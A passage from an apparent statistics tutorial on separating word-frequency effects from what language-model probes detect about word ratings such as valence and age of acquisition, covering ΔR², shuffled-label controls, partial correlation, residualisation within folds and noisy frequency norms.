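A simpler approach is to subtract the baseline's score from the ordinary probe's, but this can underestimate what the vectors add. Suppose frequency alone predicts age of acquisition with an R² of .35, the vectors alone reach .60 and the two together reach .65. Subtraction gives .25, but the vectors add .30 to what frequency predicts. The other .05 is information in the frequency counts that the probe could not extract from the vectors. Subtraction deducts it from the probe's score even though that score never included it.

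Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) proposed the joint comparison for this reason in *Conditional probing*. Their example is a representation that encodes a word's part of speech only when the word alone doesn't determine it. Since few words are ambiguous in this way, the representation would score below a baseline given only the word, and subtracting the baseline's score would give a negative result. The joint comparison measures what the representation adds for the ambiguous words.

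The choice of method also changed their conclusions about layers. They used a word's input vector as the baseline and measured what later layers of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, add about part of speech. With simple subtraction, this information seemed to fade in later layers. The joint comparison showed that only the information already available in the input vector faded, while the rest persisted much deeper into the network. For named entities and sentiment, the two methods showed the same trends.

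In the age of acquisition example, frequency also explains .30 of the .60 that the vectors explain. For this shared part, the probe may be using frequency itself, or it may be using something about early learning that correlates with frequency. ΔR² excludes the shared part in either case, so it is a cautious measure of what the vectors contain.

#### Practical problems

Ridge regression can make the joint probe's gain over the frequency-only baseline look too small, or even negative. By default, it penalises all weights equally, so it may shrink the weight on log frequency along with those on the thousands of numbers in the vector. Leaving the covariates' weights unpenalised solves this.

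The number of covariates also affects the comparison. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) studied probes that test whether a model saw a benchmark during training. The baseline was a probe on superficial properties of the text, fitted with the same folds and random seeds. In simulations with no real effect, enlarging the baseline from 96 numbers per item to 1,200 lowered its accuracy from 65% to 57%, because a probe with more inputs needs more data to find the right weights. Testing the largest gain across layers then produced a false positive 99% of the time, compared with 3% for the smaller baseline. A baseline may therefore perform poorly because it has too many inputs for the amount of data. A few well-chosen covariates are safer than hundreds of spelling features, although the model's long vectors are then harder to fit than the baseline, which tends to make the gain too small.

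The gain is also an uncertain estimate. Braun's final method subtracts a different baseline, estimated from a random split of the data. Repeating the split showed that this baseline varied more than the chance distribution used for the test. Accounting for that variation raised the p-value of the only significant result from .0075 to .0745. Researchers reporting ΔR² should therefore repeat the whole comparison over several random splits of the words and report the spread.

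### What shuffled labels test

Many probing studies use shuffled labels as their main control, but shuffling cannot replace a frequency baseline, because it also brings r(f, y) close to zero. By the formula above, a probe that uses only frequency then scores close to zero on the shuffled ratings, so nearly all of its score on the real ratings counts as selectivity.

The method goes back to *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), which addresses a different problem, whether a probe finds grammatical information in the vectors or learns the answers for itself. Its *control task* gives each word a random part of speech from the 45 tags in the real data and keeps that tag the same in every sentence. Nothing in the language predicts the random tags, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

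They tested two kinds of probe on vectors from ELMo, a language model that predates BERT:

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the neural network is far better at memorising the control task's arbitrary tags. Its high accuracy on parts of speech is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo's vectors. As Belinkov notes in *Probing Classifiers*, the control task measures how well a probe memorises words.

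*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) disputes this design because a word such as *love* can be a noun or a verb in real language but always has the same tag in the control task. The paper proposes comparing the information in the vectors before and after applying a *control function* that removes some of that information. If the function reduces each vector to the word's frequency, this amounts to subtracting a frequency-only baseline. Belinkov reports that later work found the two criteria almost equivalent for comparing probes. However, control functions, unlike shuffled labels, let the researcher choose what to compare the vectors with.

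Shuffling is even less informative for word ratings than for parts of speech. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, many words in the test sentences also appeared in the training sentences, so memorisation could raise the score. A dataset for a valence probe normally contains each word only once, so the test words are all new and memorising the training words doesn't help. Almost any probe will therefore score at or below zero on shuffled ratings. Shuffling can still reveal mistakes in the procedure. Braun uses random labels only for this, with a separate baseline for superficial properties, and notes that success on random labels usually means that information from the test data has leaked into training.

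Comparing the model with an untrained copy of itself, another common control, also doesn't rule out frequency as an explanation. The untrained copy has random vectors, which carry little information about frequency beyond how the tokenizer splits words. A trained model can outperform it just by learning which words are common.

Recent papers still infer too much from tests with shuffled labels. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports a probe that predicts whether medical answers are correct. It scores .71 to .77 on a scale where .5 is chance, and .49 on average when the labels are shuffled. The paper concludes that the probe detects correctness and not "spurious structure". But if correct answers differed from incorrect ones in length or vocabulary, a probe that relied on that difference would also fall to chance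 after shuffling. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) similarly treats high selectivity as a sign that models capture more than surface correlations.

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses shuffled labels to test whether a probe depends on the pairing of vectors and labels. Separately, it trains another classifier on word counts from the text to measure how much the wording alone reveals. For word ratings, a frequency-only baseline similarly measures how much word frequency alone predicts.

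### Shuffling within frequency bands

To make shuffling sensitive to frequency, the researcher sorts the words into narrow bands by log frequency and shuffles the ratings only within each band. Common words then get ratings from other common words, which preserves the overall relationship between rating and frequency. A probe that relies on frequency scores almost as well on the shuffled ratings as on the real ones, so its selectivity is close to zero. Any remaining selectivity must come from differences between words in the same band.

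*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this approach for a different confound. Its probes predict which of a model's internal states from a chain of reasoning will help the model solve a task when inserted into a direct answer. Earlier states help more often, so a probe could succeed just by detecting a state's position. The paper therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position. On a scale where .5 is chance and 1 is perfect, all 50 probes scored higher with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, by an average of .284 for Llama 3.1 8B and .263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

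In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the vectors in Pythia-160M's output table reveal which of 35 broad categories, such as animals, a word belongs to. Median accuracy rose from 50% before training to 87% at the end. As one control, they used a probe that had only simple properties of each token, including its frequency, length and vector length. This probe predicted some categories well early in training, but the full vectors were more accurate by step 512. As another control, they shuffled the category labels within groups of tokens that were similar in these properties. By step 1,000, all 35 categories scored above the 95th percentile of the shuffled results.

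Shuffling within bands and ΔR² address the same question, but shuffling requires no assumption about the shape of the curve. It only works if the bands are narrow, because frequency still varies inside a wide one. Each added covariate also divides the words into smaller groups, until some contain too few words to shuffle. With more than two or three covariates, regression is usually more practical.

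### What layer profiles can show

Tikhomirova and Wulff offer the broadest test of word ratings so far, with selectivity as their main measure. They probed every layer of five encoders, such as BERT, and five decoders with up to 32 billion parameters. The 58 features come from Hussain and colleagues' collection and include ten measures of log frequency, five of contextual diversity, two norms each for valence, arousal and dominance, and one for concreteness.

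They warn in their methods section that linear probes may exploit correlations with other lexical properties, and they present selectivity as a remedy, but it does not correct for frequency. If the vectors held frequency and nothing else relevant to age of acquisition, the probe could still reach an R² of .35. Selectivity subtracts the probe's score on shuffled ratings from this value. Those scores lie between −.58 and −.01 in the study, so subtracting them would raise the result to between .36 and .93.

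Subtracting the shuffled scores can also change which layer appears to encode a feature best. In the encoders, the best layer was in the last fifth of the layers in 30% of cases by raw R², but in only 7% by selectivity. The shuffled scores must therefore differ between layers, possibly because the probes overfit more in some than in others.

The study's layer profiles are better evidence about frequency than its selectivity scores. To summarise where a feature is easiest to predict, Tikhomirova and Wulff calculate a centre of mass:

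centre of mass = Σ (ℓ / L) × sₗ / Σ sₗ

Here ℓ is the layer's number, L is the number of layers, and sₗ is the selectivity at that layer minus the lowest selectivity at any layer. A low value means the feature is most accessible early in the network. Frequency was most accessible early, and valence and concreteness later. The order of features was broadly similar across all ten models. Correlations between models were above .30 for every pair and above .70 for some pairs of the same type. They remained strong without the frequency and diversity features.

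This difference would be hard to explain if the valence probes relied only on frequency. By the formula above, a frequency-only probe's R² for valence at any layer is at most .033 times that layer's R² for log frequency. Valence R² would then rise and fall across layers with frequency R², at a much smaller scale, and peak at the same layer. A later peak is evidence that something besides frequency contributes to the valence probes' scores, and the same reasoning applies to concreteness.

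The profiles do not show how much frequency contributes, or whether the other contributor is valence or a different correlated property that becomes accessible later, such as part of speech. A probe could rely on frequency in early layers and valence in later ones and still peak late. The peaks are also shallow. With vectors taken in context, selectivity stayed at 80–90% of its maximum through much of the network, so a feature that peaks late may be almost as easy to predict from early layers.

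Tikhomirova and Wulff acknowledge that their analysis does not fully disentangle overlapping features, so they interpret the profiles as the relative accessibility of correlated dimensions. They still consider the differences between categories meaningful, which seems fair for valence and concreteness because these are only weakly tied to frequency. The case is weaker for age of acquisition, where any layer that encodes frequency could produce a substantial score from frequency alone.

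Calculating ΔR² at each layer would show more clearly where the model's vectors add most to what frequency already predicts. The frequency-only baseline does not involve the model, so it is the same at every layer, and subtracting it from each layer's score lowers the whole profile without changing its shape. ΔR² comes from fitting frequency and the vectors together, which can change the shape, as it did for parts of speech in RoBERTa.

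## Partial correlation and residualisation, step by step

A partial correlation is the correlation between a probe's outputs and the ratings after subtracting from each what log frequency predicts. It requires only the outputs, the ratings and the word counts, so a researcher can calculate it for an existing probe without access to the model. It can distinguish two probes with identical scores when frequency explains almost none of one score and nearly all of the other.

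### From two regressions to one formula

As before, p is the probe's prediction for a held-out word, f the word's log frequency and y its rating, all rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Subtracting what log frequency predicts from the rating and from the output leaves two *residuals* for each word:

e_y = y − r(f, y) × f

e_p = p − r(p, f) × f

*Residualisation* means replacing a variable by its residual. The partial correlation, written r(p, y | f), is the ordinary correlation between the residuals e_p and e_y.

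There is a shortcut that needs only three correlations. Multiplying the two residuals together and averaging over words gives r(p, y) − r(p, f) × r(f, y). The averages of their squares are 1 − r(p, f)² and 1 − r(f, y)². A correlation is the average product divided by the square root of the two average squares multiplied together, so

r(p, y | f) = [r(p, y) − r(p, f) × r(f, y)] / √[(1 − r(p, f)²) × (1 − r(f, y)²)]

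The product subtracted in the numerator is the score that the frequency link alone would produce. The denominator adjusts for residuals varying less than the original variables, so a partial correlation can be higher than the original one. If a probe for age of acquisition scored .60 and its output had no correlation with frequency, the partial correlation would be .74, because removing frequency takes away variation in the ratings that the probe had failed to predict.

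### Two probes with the same score

Two invented probes, one for valence and one for age of acquisition, each correlate at .60 with the ratings, but their correlations with log frequency are very different.

| Step | Valence | Age of acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| Output and rating, r(p, y) | .60 | .60 |
| Output and log frequency, r(p, f) | .30 | −.90 |
| Rating and log frequency, r(f, y) | .18 | −.59 |
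| Product of the two frequency correlations | .054 | .531 |
| Numerator | .546 | .069 |
| Denominator | .938 | .352 |
| Partial correlation | .58 | .20 |

Controlling for frequency barely lowers the valence probe's score, although the probe's output carries some frequency information unrelated to valence. If the output tracked frequency only through valence, its correlation with log frequency would be about .60 × .18, or .11, but it is .30. The extra frequency information has little effect on the score because frequency is only weakly correlated with valence.

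For age of acquisition, the frequency link alone would produce a correlation of .53, so most of the observed .60 could reflect word frequency alone. The partial correlation of .20 is also sensitive to small changes, because it depends on the small difference between .60 and .53. If the probe had scored .55 instead of .60, with everything else the same, the partial correlation would have dropped to .05. The same change in the valence probe's score would lower its partial correlation only from .58 to .53.

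Partial correlations can also separate two frequency measures that overlap. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions about people and things under different names, such as *Pelé* and *Edson Arantes do Nascimento*. They counted how often each name occurred in the training data (the name count) and how often the person or thing occurred under any name (the entity count). Both log counts correlated positively with accuracy in every model whose training data they could count. For Pythia-12B, on questions that used the title of the Wikipedia article, accuracy had a partial correlation of .148 with the entity count after controlling for the name count, and −.009 with the name count after controlling for the entity count. The name count therefore had no detectable link of its own to accuracy on these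 questions.

### Semipartial correlation

A *semipartial correlation* removes frequency from only one of the two variables. If a researcher removes it from the output and leaves the ratings alone, the formula loses one term from the denominator:

semipartial r = [r(p, y) − r(p, f) × r(f, y)] / √(1 − r(p, f)²)

Removing frequency from the ratings alone leaves √(1 − r(f, y)²) instead. The invented probes then have four possible scores each.

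| Frequency removed from | Valence | Age of acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | .60 | .60 |
| Output only | .57 | .16 |
| Rating only | .56 | .09 |
| Both | .58 | .20 |

A paper could report any of the three corrected values for age of acquisition as the correlation "after controlling for frequency", and the largest is more than twice the smallest. The paper therefore needs to state which variable it residualised.

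The version that removes frequency from the output has a useful interpretation. Its square is the gain in R² from adding the output to a regression that already contains log frequency. The gain is 33 percentage points for valence (.57²) and 2.5 for age of acquisition (.16²). The squared partial correlation expresses the same gain as a share of the variation that frequency leaves unexplained:

r(p, y | f)² = ΔR² / (1 − R² of frequency alone)

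For the age of acquisition probe, this is .025 / .652, or about 4%. The semipartial correlation is better for measuring how much of the variance in people's ratings the probe explains, while the partial correlation is better for measuring how well the probe predicts differences among words of equal frequency. The partial correlation also lets us compare features that depend on frequency to different degrees, because it excludes the variance in ratings that frequency explains.

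### What to residualise

A researcher can residualise the ratings, the probe's output or the vectors, and each choice answers a different question.

| Residualised variable | Question |
|---|---|
| The ratings | Can a new probe predict the part of the ratings that frequency does not? |
| The output | Does an existing probe predict more than its frequency information allows? |
| Every dimension of the vectors | How well can a new probe do without any linear trace of log frequency? |

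To residualise the valence ratings, the researcher regresses them on log frequency and trains a new probe to predict the residuals. A residual measures how pleasant a word is compared with other words of its frequency, so the probe no longer predicts valence itself. For example, people rate *party* and *sunrise* as equally pleasant, but *party* is 21 times as common. The regression predicts a valence about half a point higher for *party*, so *sunrise* gets the higher residual.

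Removing frequency changes valence little, but it can change a feature closely tied to frequency. *Important considerations in using statistical procedures to control for nuisance variables* recommends reporting how much variance the original variable shares with its residual. With one covariate, this is 1 minus the squared correlation between the original variable and the covariate. Valence ratings share 97% of their variance with their residuals, and age of acquisition ratings share 65%. The output of the invented age of acquisition probe shares only 19%, so its residual is largely a different variable.

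**Output.** The researcher leaves the probe unchanged and residualises its predictions for held-out words. This is the natural way to check a published result. However, a probe that learned to rely on frequency may not use other information in the vectors, so a low partial correlation shows the limits of that probe, not necessarily of the model.

To residualise vectors, the researcher regresses each of their thousands of dimensions separately on log frequency and keeps the residuals. If none of these residuals correlates with log frequency, no weighted sum of them can either, so a linear probe cannot detect any linear trace of frequency. Concept erasure methods have the same goal but are more thorough.

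Residualising the inputs with a linear regression can leave a nonlinear trace of the confound, which a more flexible probe can find. For this reason, Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2020) argue in *Controlling for effects of confounding variables on machine learning predictions* that residualising the inputs is insufficient. They propose adjusting the predictions instead and dividing the model's performance into a part explained by the confounds and a part independent of them. In both real and simulated data, this avoided false positives that adjusting the inputs had produced. Their argument is strongest for flexible models. For linear probes, adding nonlinear terms to the regressions removes much of the problem, but adjusting the predictions as a second check takes little extra work.

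### When residualising agrees with multiple regression

Instead of residualising, a researcher could put the output and log frequency into one regression and read off the output's coefficient. The *Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem* describes when the two approaches agree. A predictor's coefficient in a regression with several predictors equals the coefficient from a regression on that predictor's residual, after removing everything the other predictors explain. Economists named the theorem after papers from 1933 and 1963, but *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) traces equivalent results to the statistician Yule in 1907.

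*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) stresses that the theorem requires residualising the predictor, whereas residualising the outcome makes no difference to the coefficient. In the invented age of acquisition example, a regression that includes log frequency gives the probe's output a coefficient of .069 / (1 − .81) = .36. Residualising the output also gives .36, whether or not the ratings are residualised too. Residualising only the ratings gives .069, less than a fifth of the correct value.

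The same mistake is usually less serious when a researcher residualises the ratings and then trains a new probe on whole vectors. If one direction in the vectors mixes early learning with frequency and another tracks frequency alone, the probe can give the first a positive weight and use the second to cancel out its frequency component. If log frequency is an exact linear function of the vectors, ordinary regression gives the same fit as residualising both sides. The less accurately the vectors encode log frequency, the worse the probe's fit may be by comparison.

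#### Credit for the shared part

Problems arise when researchers put a residualised predictor into a regression alongside the variable they removed from it. In *What residualizing predictors in regression analyses does*, Wurm and Fisicaro (2014) found this practice in at least a dozen 2012 papers from three leading journals on language and cognition. Many researchers used it because they worried about correlated predictors, and some believed it gave a truer estimate of the residualised variable's effect.

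The table shows its actual consequences for the age of acquisition probe. Each row is a regression that predicts the original ratings.

| Predictors | Coefficient of output | Coefficient of log frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Output alone | .60 | – |
| Log frequency alone | – | −.59 |
| Both, unchanged | .36 | −.26 |
| Residualised output and log frequency | .36 | −.59 |
| Output and residualised log frequency | .60 | −.26 |

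The last three regressions all have an R² of .37. Residualising the output against frequency leaves the output's coefficient unchanged but changes frequency's, because everything the two predictors share is now attributed to frequency. Residualising frequency against the output attributes the shared part to the output, whose coefficient returns to .60, the same as with no control for frequency. A researcher who residualises frequency instead of the output can therefore report a regression that includes frequency but does not control for it.

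Wurm and Fisicaro showed the effect of residualising with real reading times for seven sentences, each read by ten people. Longer sentences also tended to introduce more new people or things, and the two counts had a correlation of .696. In a regression with both, the number of new items had no significant effect (t = 1.57). After they residualised sentence length, the result for length stayed exactly the same, but the t-value for new items rose to 4.96, even though the counts of new items had not changed. One reviewer suggested residualising each predictor against the other, but this only reverses the sign of their correlation, from .696 to −.696.

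In simulations with two predictors correlated at .75, residualising the stronger one raised the chance of a significant result for the weaker one from 6% to 62%. Wurm and Fisicaro recommend a single regression with the original predictors when the aim is to find what each one adds.

*Enlarging of the sample to address multicollinearity* (2024) describes the technique more favourably, as similar to the theorem, and cites earlier work that supports using it instead of ridge regression when predictors are correlated. The disagreement is mostly about the coefficient of the predictor that stays unchanged. In a probing study, that predictor is frequency, and its coefficient is rarely of interest. Residualising the output is therefore safe as long as nobody interprets the frequency coefficient as the separate effect of frequency.

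A deeper objection concerns what a residual means. Wurm and Fisicaro cite an analysis by Breaugh in which greater height predicts more rebounds among basketball players, but only if the regression does not control for weight. Height and weight are so closely connected that we cannot infer from this result what would happen if they were not. Similarly, a partial correlation for age of acquisition describes how the probe performs among words of similar frequency in the actual language, not in a language where children learn rare words as early as common ones.

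#### Ridge regression and standard errors

The theorem applies to ordinary regression, but most probes use ridge regression. *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (Snoek, Miletić and Scholte, 2018) points out that ridge coefficients do not necessarily reflect what each predictor contributes by itself. The theorem's result still holds if the penalty applies only to the vector's weights. Minimising the error over the unpenalised covariates first leaves a ridge regression of the residualised ratings on the residualised vectors, with the same penalty. The joint probe described earlier leaves the covariates unpenalised, so it learns the same vector weights as a probe trained on residuals, provided that the researcher does not rescale the residuals before training.

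Snoek and colleagues also warn that adding confounds as predictors controls for them in the coefficients but not in the overall fit, so a joint probe's R² still has to be compared with that of the frequency-only baseline.

Standard errors need a small correction too. Software that receives only residuals does not know how many covariates went into making them, so it overestimates the amount of information left. *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020) gives the exact relationship for ordinary regression:

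correct variance = variance from residuals × (n − L) / (n − K − L)

Here n is the number of words, K is the number of covariates including the constant, and L is the number of predictors of interest. With 4,000 words and ten covariates, the difference is negligible, but with 100 words, 20 covariates and a constant, the uncorrected standard error is 11% too small.

### Residualising inside the folds

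A researcher who residualises the vectors before training a probe must fit the regressions on frequency using only the training words. Snoek and colleagues found that residualising the whole dataset once and then dividing it into folds can push a probe's accuracy below chance.

They predicted whether brain scans of 217 people came from women or men. The confound was brain size, which resembles word frequency in that it affects measurements throughout the scan. Brain size correlated with gender at .59 or .65, depending on how they measured it, about as strong as the link between age of acquisition and log frequency. Predictions from brain size alone scored about .8, where chance is .5, and predictions from the scans scored up to about .85 without controlling for brain size.

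When Snoek and colleagues regressed brain size out of the whole dataset at once, scores for predicting gender fell significantly below .5 in many of the analyses. When they refitted the regression within each training set, scores were about .7. Differences in local brain structure therefore helped to predict gender, but the whole-dataset method had not shown this.

When the confound matches the labels perfectly, residualising the whole dataset forces the two groups to have identical averages on every measurement. If women score slightly higher than men on some measurement in the training set, they must score lower in the test set for the overall averages to match. The classifier therefore learns a pattern that is reversed in the test set. In simulations with no real signal, accuracy fell to 0% with a perfectly matched confound and 1,000 measurements. The bias was weaker with fewer measurements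 or a weaker confound. Refitting the regression in each training set kept accuracy at chance throughout.

For word probes, the bias should be small for valence, which correlates only weakly with frequency, and larger for age of acquisition. Using more words also reduces the bias, because the folds differ less by chance, but the thousands of dimensions in each vector increase it. The bias makes a probe look too weak, so a researcher who takes the shortcut could wrongly conclude that frequency explained everything.

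Something similar may have happened in brain research. Snoek and colleagues describe a 2013 study in which Todd and colleagues used the whole-dataset method to control for reaction time, which eliminated the apparent evidence that brain activity carried information about rules. Woolgar and colleagues later controlled for reaction time in a different way and found the information in many brain areas. Snoek and colleagues suggest the bias could explain the earlier result, though they did not reanalyse the data.

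*Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* supports the recommendation using a different kind of brain scan, with brain size and age as the confounds. Regressions fitted within the training folds gave scores closer to the performance on new data, though results were mixed when the new data came from a different population. Similarly, a correction fitted on everyday words may work poorly on technical ones. *Family lexicon* used the fold-wise method to control for the length of people's and places' names when relating language models to brain responses.

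Snoek and colleagues also tested discarding participants until brain size and gender no longer correlated significantly. This removed 40–46% of the sample, yet scores often stayed the same or rose. The discarded participants were disproportionately hard to classify, so the remaining sample was artificially easy. Dropping words from an existing dataset to balance frequency could inflate a probe's score in the same way.

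### A procedure for several covariates

The three-correlation formula works only for a single covariate. With several, the researcher still correlates residuals, but gets them by regressing each variable on all the covariates together. In the formulas below, C is a table with one row per word and one column per covariate, plus a column of ones for the constant, and X is a table of the words' vectors.

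1. Choose the covariates, for example log subtitle frequency, log training frequency, word length and number of tokens.
2. Add curved terms for frequency, either its square or a spline. Use only the training words to decide where the pieces of a spline meet.
3. Divide the words into folds and set one fold aside for testing.
4. Using the training words only, regress every dimension of the vectors on the covariates: B = (CᵀC)⁻¹CᵀX.
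5. Apply the same B to both sets: residual vectors = X − CB. Do not fit a new regression to the test words.
6. Treat the ratings in the same way, with coefficients from the training words.
7. Train the probe on the residual vectors and ratings of the training words. Choose the ridge penalty by dividing the training words again and repeating steps 4 to 6 inside each division.
8. Predict the residual ratings of the test words and record the correlation and R².
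9. Repeat for every fold, then for several random divisions into folds.

To check an existing probe, the researcher can residualise its held-out predictions instead of the vectors. This requires no further training, so it avoids the problem of opposite patterns in the training and test sets. But cross-validation trains a slightly different probe for each fold, and the probes' predictions may have different averages. Calculating the partial correlation within each fold and then averaging the results avoids pooling predictions with different averages.

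Step 2 matters because a vector component that rises and then falls with frequency can have zero correlation with log frequency. A linear correction then leaves it unchanged, but adding a squared term removes most of the curve.

Covariates can also interact. *Optimising network modelling methods for fMRI*, a study that predicts characteristics such as intelligence from brain scans, controls for sex, age, age squared and products of sex and age. In a study of words, including the product of log frequency and part of speech would allow the relationship between frequency and the ratings to differ between nouns and verbs. Each extra term adds at least one coefficient to estimate from the same data, so interactions are worth adding only when there is reason to expect them and the sample contains thousands of words.

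### Confidence intervals

A partial correlation is an estimate from a particular sample of words, and another sample would give a slightly different value. The simplest way to measure this uncertainty is to resample the words:

1. Keep each word's prediction, rating and covariates together as one row.
2. Draw as many rows as there are words, at random and with replacement, so that some words appear several times and others not at all.
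3. Calculate the partial correlation from the new sample, including the regressions on the covariates.
4. Repeat several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

When the data are close to normally distributed, a standard formula approximates the interval's width. It converts the partial correlation r to z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − k − 3) for n words and k covariates. The intervals for the two invented probes are as follows.

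| Number of words | Valence (.58) | Age of acquisition (.20) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | .48 to .67 | .06 to .33 |
| 4,000 | .56 to .60 | .17 to .23 |

With 200 words, the age of acquisition probe could have almost no information beyond frequency or a fair amount.

A researcher can test whether the correction made a difference by calculating both the original and the partial correlation in every resample, then finding the confidence interval for their difference. Comparing two separate intervals is less precise because the two correlations come from the same words and tend to rise and fall together.

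Resampling finished predictions ignores the uncertainty from training the probe. To include it, the researcher has to repeat the whole procedure for every resample, keeping all copies of a word in the same fold so that the probe is never tested on a word it was trained on. Related forms such as *play* and *played* also have ratings and vectors that are not independent, so resampling whole word families instead of single words gives a more accurate interval.

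### Representational similarity analysis

Some studies compare pairs of words instead of training a probe. *Representational similarity analysis* tests whether words that are close together in the model's vectors are also similar in some other respect, such as their ratings. Frequency can confound this comparison too, and partial correlation works in much the same way:

1. For every pair of words, calculate the distance between their vectors, for example 1 minus their cosine similarity.
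2. For the same pairs, calculate the absolute difference in rating, |yᵢ − yⱼ|, and in log frequency, |fᵢ − fⱼ|.
3. Correlate the vector distances with the rating differences while controlling for the frequency differences. Researchers often use ranks here, because distances need not rise in a straight line with rating differences.

Each list of pairs is usually arranged as a square matrix with the words along both sides, so the covariate is a matrix of frequency differences. *Party* and *sunrise* have the same valence but differ by 1.33 in log frequency, so a model whose distances reflected only frequency would place them far apart.

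Taking absolute differences weakens the relationship between ratings and frequency, because it discards the direction of each difference. If the variables are normally distributed, a correlation with log frequency of .18 for valence becomes about .03 between the two matrices, and one of −.59 for age of acquisition becomes about .31. Differences in frequency can therefore explain very little of a similarity result for valence, but they remain a serious concern for age of acquisition.

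Snoek and colleagues note that some brain studies remove the covariate only from the matrix of brain responses, which gives a semipartial correlation, while others also remove it from the matrix under study, which gives a partial correlation. They add that fitting the regression within folds is irrelevant to most of these studies, because they usually have no training and test sets. It could matter for distance measures that use cross-validation.

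A matrix of frequency differences can also miss part of the confound. In BERT, the vectors of common words are more spread out, so two equally common words may be farther apart if both are common than if both are rare. This becomes a confound if the ratings also vary more, or less, among common words than among rare ones. Adding a second matrix with each pair's average log frequency controls for this.

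The number of pairs overstates the amount of data. A study of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs, but each word appears in 999 of them, so a single unusual vector affects hundreds of distances. Confidence intervals should therefore come from resampling words and rebuilding the matrices each time. A resample can contain the same word more than once, and the researcher has to leave out pairs of identical words because their distance and rating difference are both zero, which would artificially strengthen the correlation.

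## Where statistical control goes wrong

A partial correlation removes the influence of frequency only if the frequency norm is accurate, the fitted line or curve matches the real relationship, and frequency is not itself a result of the feature under study. If any condition fails, the corrected score can be too high or too low. The choice of words and the type of probe can also cause errors. Most of these problems are minor for valence, which is weakly tied to frequency, and serious for age of acquisition.

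### Noisy frequency norms

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate measurement error with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. In a simulation of 120 summer days, the two correlated at .49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced this to −.02, as it should. They then replaced the recorded temperature with people's ratings of how hot each day felt. These ratings had a *reliability* of .40, meaning that the real temperature accounted for 40% of their variation and noise for the rest. Controlling for the ratings left a partial correlation of .33. When they repeated the simulation 10,000 times, ice cream sales appeared to predict deaths "over and above" heat in 92% of the runs.

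An inaccurate frequency norm has the same effect on a probe. Suppose a probe's output and the ratings are related only through a word's true log frequency, which correlates at .9 with the output and .6 with the ratings. The available norm has a reliability of .8.

1. The output correlates with the ratings at .9 × .6 = .54, entirely because of frequency.
2. Noise multiplies each correlation with frequency by the square root of the reliability, √.8 = .894. The norm therefore correlates at .805 with the output and .537 with the ratings.
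3. The partial correlation formula subtracts .805 × .537 = .432 from .54, which leaves .108.
4. Dividing by √[(1 − .805²) × (1 − .537²)] = .501 gives a partial correlation of .22.

The true partial correlation is zero. Adding words does not help, because the error does not come from sampling. A partial correlation of .22 is 1.5 standard errors above zero with 50 words, which could pass for chance, but 14 with 4,000 words, which will make the researcher confident of a false conclusion. Westfall and Yarkoni found the same pattern more generally. When a confound correlates at only .2 with both variables and is measured with a reliability of .8, a test that should give false positives 5% of the time gives them 25% of the time with 30,000 observations.

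The leftover correlation depends on how strongly the ratings correlate with frequency. The table shows the same calculation for other reliabilities, with the output's correlation with true frequency held at .9.

| Reliability of the norm | Leftover if ratings correlate with true frequency at .6 | Leftover if they correlate at .18 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| .95 | .07 | .02 |
| .9 | .13 | .03 |
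| .8 | .22 | .06 |
| .6 | .34 | .09 |

The middle column resembles the case of age of acquisition, and the right-hand column resembles the case of valence. A leftover of .06 would still be statistically significant with 4,000 words, but it is far too small to explain a valence probe that scores .5 or .6.

Chance errors in SUBTLEX-US are small except for rare words. The larger problem is that subtitles are only a stand-in for the text a model learned from. If log frequency in SUBTLEX-US correlated at .89 with log frequency in the training corpus, its reliability as a measure of training frequency would be about .8. Comparing one half of the subtitles with the other would not reveal this, because both halves overrepresent everyday conversation. The errors are also systematic, since subtitles make *dad* look too common and *node* too rare. Such errors may correlate with the ratings, so the real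 leftover could be larger or smaller than in the table.

Research on reading offers a possible example. *How adults’ experience with words changes over time* reviews studies in which people's ratings of a word's familiarity predicted how fast they recognised it, even after controlling for frequency. For one-syllable words, this effect shrank when researchers used better frequency measures, which suggests that the older measures had not fully controlled for frequency. For compound words, another study still found an effect with good measures. If a partial correlation in a probing study keeps falling as the frequency measures improve, it may also partly reflect uncontrolled frequency.

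#### Correcting for unreliable norms

The simplest remedy is to control for several norms at once. In the worked example, two norms, each with a reliability of .8 and independent errors, would reduce the leftover from .22 to .14, and three would reduce it to .10. Real norms often share sources, so the improvement will usually be smaller.

A *latent-variable model* goes further by treating several norms as imperfect measures of one unobserved quantity, estimating how much of each is noise, and controlling for the quantity itself. Westfall and Yarkoni tried this with 604 people who had completed two personality questionnaires. Both questionnaires measured extraversion, conscientiousness and openness, so the two measures of a trait should not have contributed separately to predicting behaviour. Across 60 kinds of behaviour, they often appeared to do so in ordinary regressions but almost never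 in latent-variable models.

Latent-variable models need more data. In one set of simulations, detecting a true partial correlation of .2 took about 200 observations with a perfectly measured covariate, 400 with a reliability of .8 and 2,300 with a reliability of .4. Word norms are usually large enough. But the models recover only what their norms have in common, so three sets of subtitle counts would give a very precise estimate of subtitle frequency but little information about training frequency. At least one of the norms should come from text that resembles the training data.

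If only one norm is available, the researcher can assume a value R for its reliability and correct the formula:

corrected r = [r(p, y) − r(p, f) × r(f, y) / R] / √[(1 − r(p, f)² / R) × (1 − r(f, y)² / R)]

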